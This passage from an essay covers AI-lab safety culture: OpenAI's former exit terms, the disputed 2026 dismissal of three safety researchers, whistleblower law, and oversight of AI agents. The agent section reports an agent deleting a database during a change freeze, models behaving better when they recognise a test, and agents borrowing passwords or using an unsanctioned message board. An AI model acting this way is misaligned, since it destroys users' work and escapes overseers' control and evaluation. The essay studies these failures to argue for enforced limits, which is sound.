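Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that forbade them ever to criticise the company or to mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he said the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After Vox reported the terms, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known that the company could take back shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI this power. OpenAI promised never to take back earned shares and released most former staff from the ban on criticism. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against people with safety concerns.

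OpenAI's exit terms directly threatened the reporting that every other safeguard depends on, and they stayed in place until an outsider exposed them. Staff who saw what their colleagues lost by leaving could conclude that criticising the company from inside was risky.

The dismissal of Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang in 2026 is much harder to judge. The Information claimed on 1 September that a new technique in OpenAI's Astra model made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning, and OpenAI began looking for the source. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set their messages to Ryan Greenblatt, the outside safety researcher whom OpenAI's investigators suspected of the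 leak, to disappear. A week later the company dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt denies being the source.

OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced by Financial Express, its research leaders wrote that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described and that the company forgives good-faith mistakes. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company describes a pattern of misconduct and does not link the dismissals to contact with the evaluator METR. A spokeswoman said that staff did not have approval to use the messaging service Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

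Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking anything. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that the company was still developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation during the work, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they then stood. Balesni says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and says she asked for its removal when she no longer needed it. She opened a sensitive message by accident and says she told the executive within minutes. OpenAI has said it had no problem with the access itself, so it presumably objected to something she did with it. All three say they never received a written explanation.

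The researchers had openly criticised OpenAI and the industry while they worked there, which favours the company's account. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* quotes a 10 September post in which Balesni said AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill everyone, and a post the next day in which Korbak said he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and glad to be allowed to say so. If the company had wanted to punish criticism, it could also have targeted many others, since 394 of its employees had signed the petition to pace AI development. But the leak inquiry could have given it a pretext to remove three influential critics, and OpenAI has not published the evidence that would rule this out.

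The test for a just culture helps to identify which facts are missing. If other researchers doing the same work also used Signal with disappearing messages, which Korbak calls basic security practice, then OpenAI punished three people for a habit it had tolerated. If it had told the three to stop and they used the setting to hide what they sent, dismissal was reasonable. Colleagues who know neither the rule nor the evidence will probably talk less to outsiders to be safe. Korbak says that some already do, although he is not a neutral witness. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that the company had earlier dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in 2024, and that it was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked.

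Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The company could do this without reopening their case. Its later rules for embedded assessors make the permitted channels clearer but narrower.

### What policies and laws protect

A company that publishes a whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI has, tells staff where to take a concern and promises that nobody will punish them for it. Outsiders can also hold the company to the published text. But the company itself decides whether it has kept its promise, so an employee who distrusts her managers has little reason to rely on it.

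California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, gives some whistleblowers protection that courts can enforce. Developers of the most powerful models may not punish or silence employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents for reporting certain dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

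The protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken this law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The engineer who found the borrowed password would struggle to claim that it posed such a danger. She would be better protected if the company had promised in its published safety framework to investigate such behaviour and then failed to do so, because the law requires large developers to follow their frameworks.

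Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of its AI Act. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and it too puts the burden of proof on the employer. Companies must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally say within three months what they have done about it. Someone who has reported to the authorities without result, or who sees an imminent danger to the public, can go to the press and still be protected. But the law mainly helps people who work in the EU, and many of the staff who test the most powerful models work elsewhere.

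Neither law seems designed for the conduct at issue in OpenAI's dismissals. A private conversation with a researcher at a non-profit is not a report to an authority, and the three saw their contacts as part of their jobs rather than whistleblowing. Safety researchers do much of their useful work in such conversations, well before anyone has a breach to report, so for now they depend on their employer's rules and tolerance for protection.

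### When the unobserved worker is an AI agent

An AI agent does not learn its developer's norms by working alongside careful people. It has no licence to lose, so immunity, legal protection and fear of dismissal do not influence it. Written instructions may not hold either. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites an incident of July 2025 in which an agent deleted a working database during a freeze on changes, after acknowledging the instruction to leave it alone. The software did not enforce the freeze. The software that runs agents therefore needs to enforce their limits, and *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) suggests conditions under which an agent must stop, such as missing evidence or an exhausted budget. Agents are easier to observe than staff in one respect, because software can record every command they give, but a model that recognises a test may behave better during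 it, as a nurse may when an auditor is visible. Staff norms still matter indirectly, since people choose an agent's permissions and decide whether to read its logs. *Bounded Loops* recommends that they also ask which test would fail if somebody deleted the enforcement.

### How much each method depends on goodwill

The table lists the methods in order of how much goodwill they need, from least to most. The order in the middle is debatable. Whistleblower law, for instance, needs hardly any goodwill from the company but a great deal of resolve from the person who uses it.

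| Method | Whose goodwill it still needs |
|---|---|
| Limits in software, with random checks of automatic records | Leaders who keep the limits switched on and pay someone to read the records |
| Error budgets that software counts | Leaders who accept the halt when it comes |
| Documentary proof, as in SUBSAFE | Workers who sign honestly and reviewers who reject incomplete files |
| Near-miss reporting with immunity | Staff who take the trouble to report and officials who act |
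| Whistleblower law | Someone willing to risk her career |
| Authority to stop work | Staff who dare to use it and managers who tolerate false alarms |
| Just culture | Managers who judge fairly after a costly accident |
| A company's own promise to welcome criticism | The managers whom staff would criticise |

A company that doubts its own culture should start with the methods at the top of the table, because they are the most likely to survive a change of leadership or a bad quarter. But they work only for hazards that somebody has already defined. An error budget can count the use of a borrowed password as an error because the company knows that agents borrow them. In May 2026, OpenAI's staff noticed agents using a message board. An error budget would have counted this only if somebody had already thought to forbid it. The company's leaders could learn of it only if the people who noticed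 it understood that it mattered and chose to pass it on.
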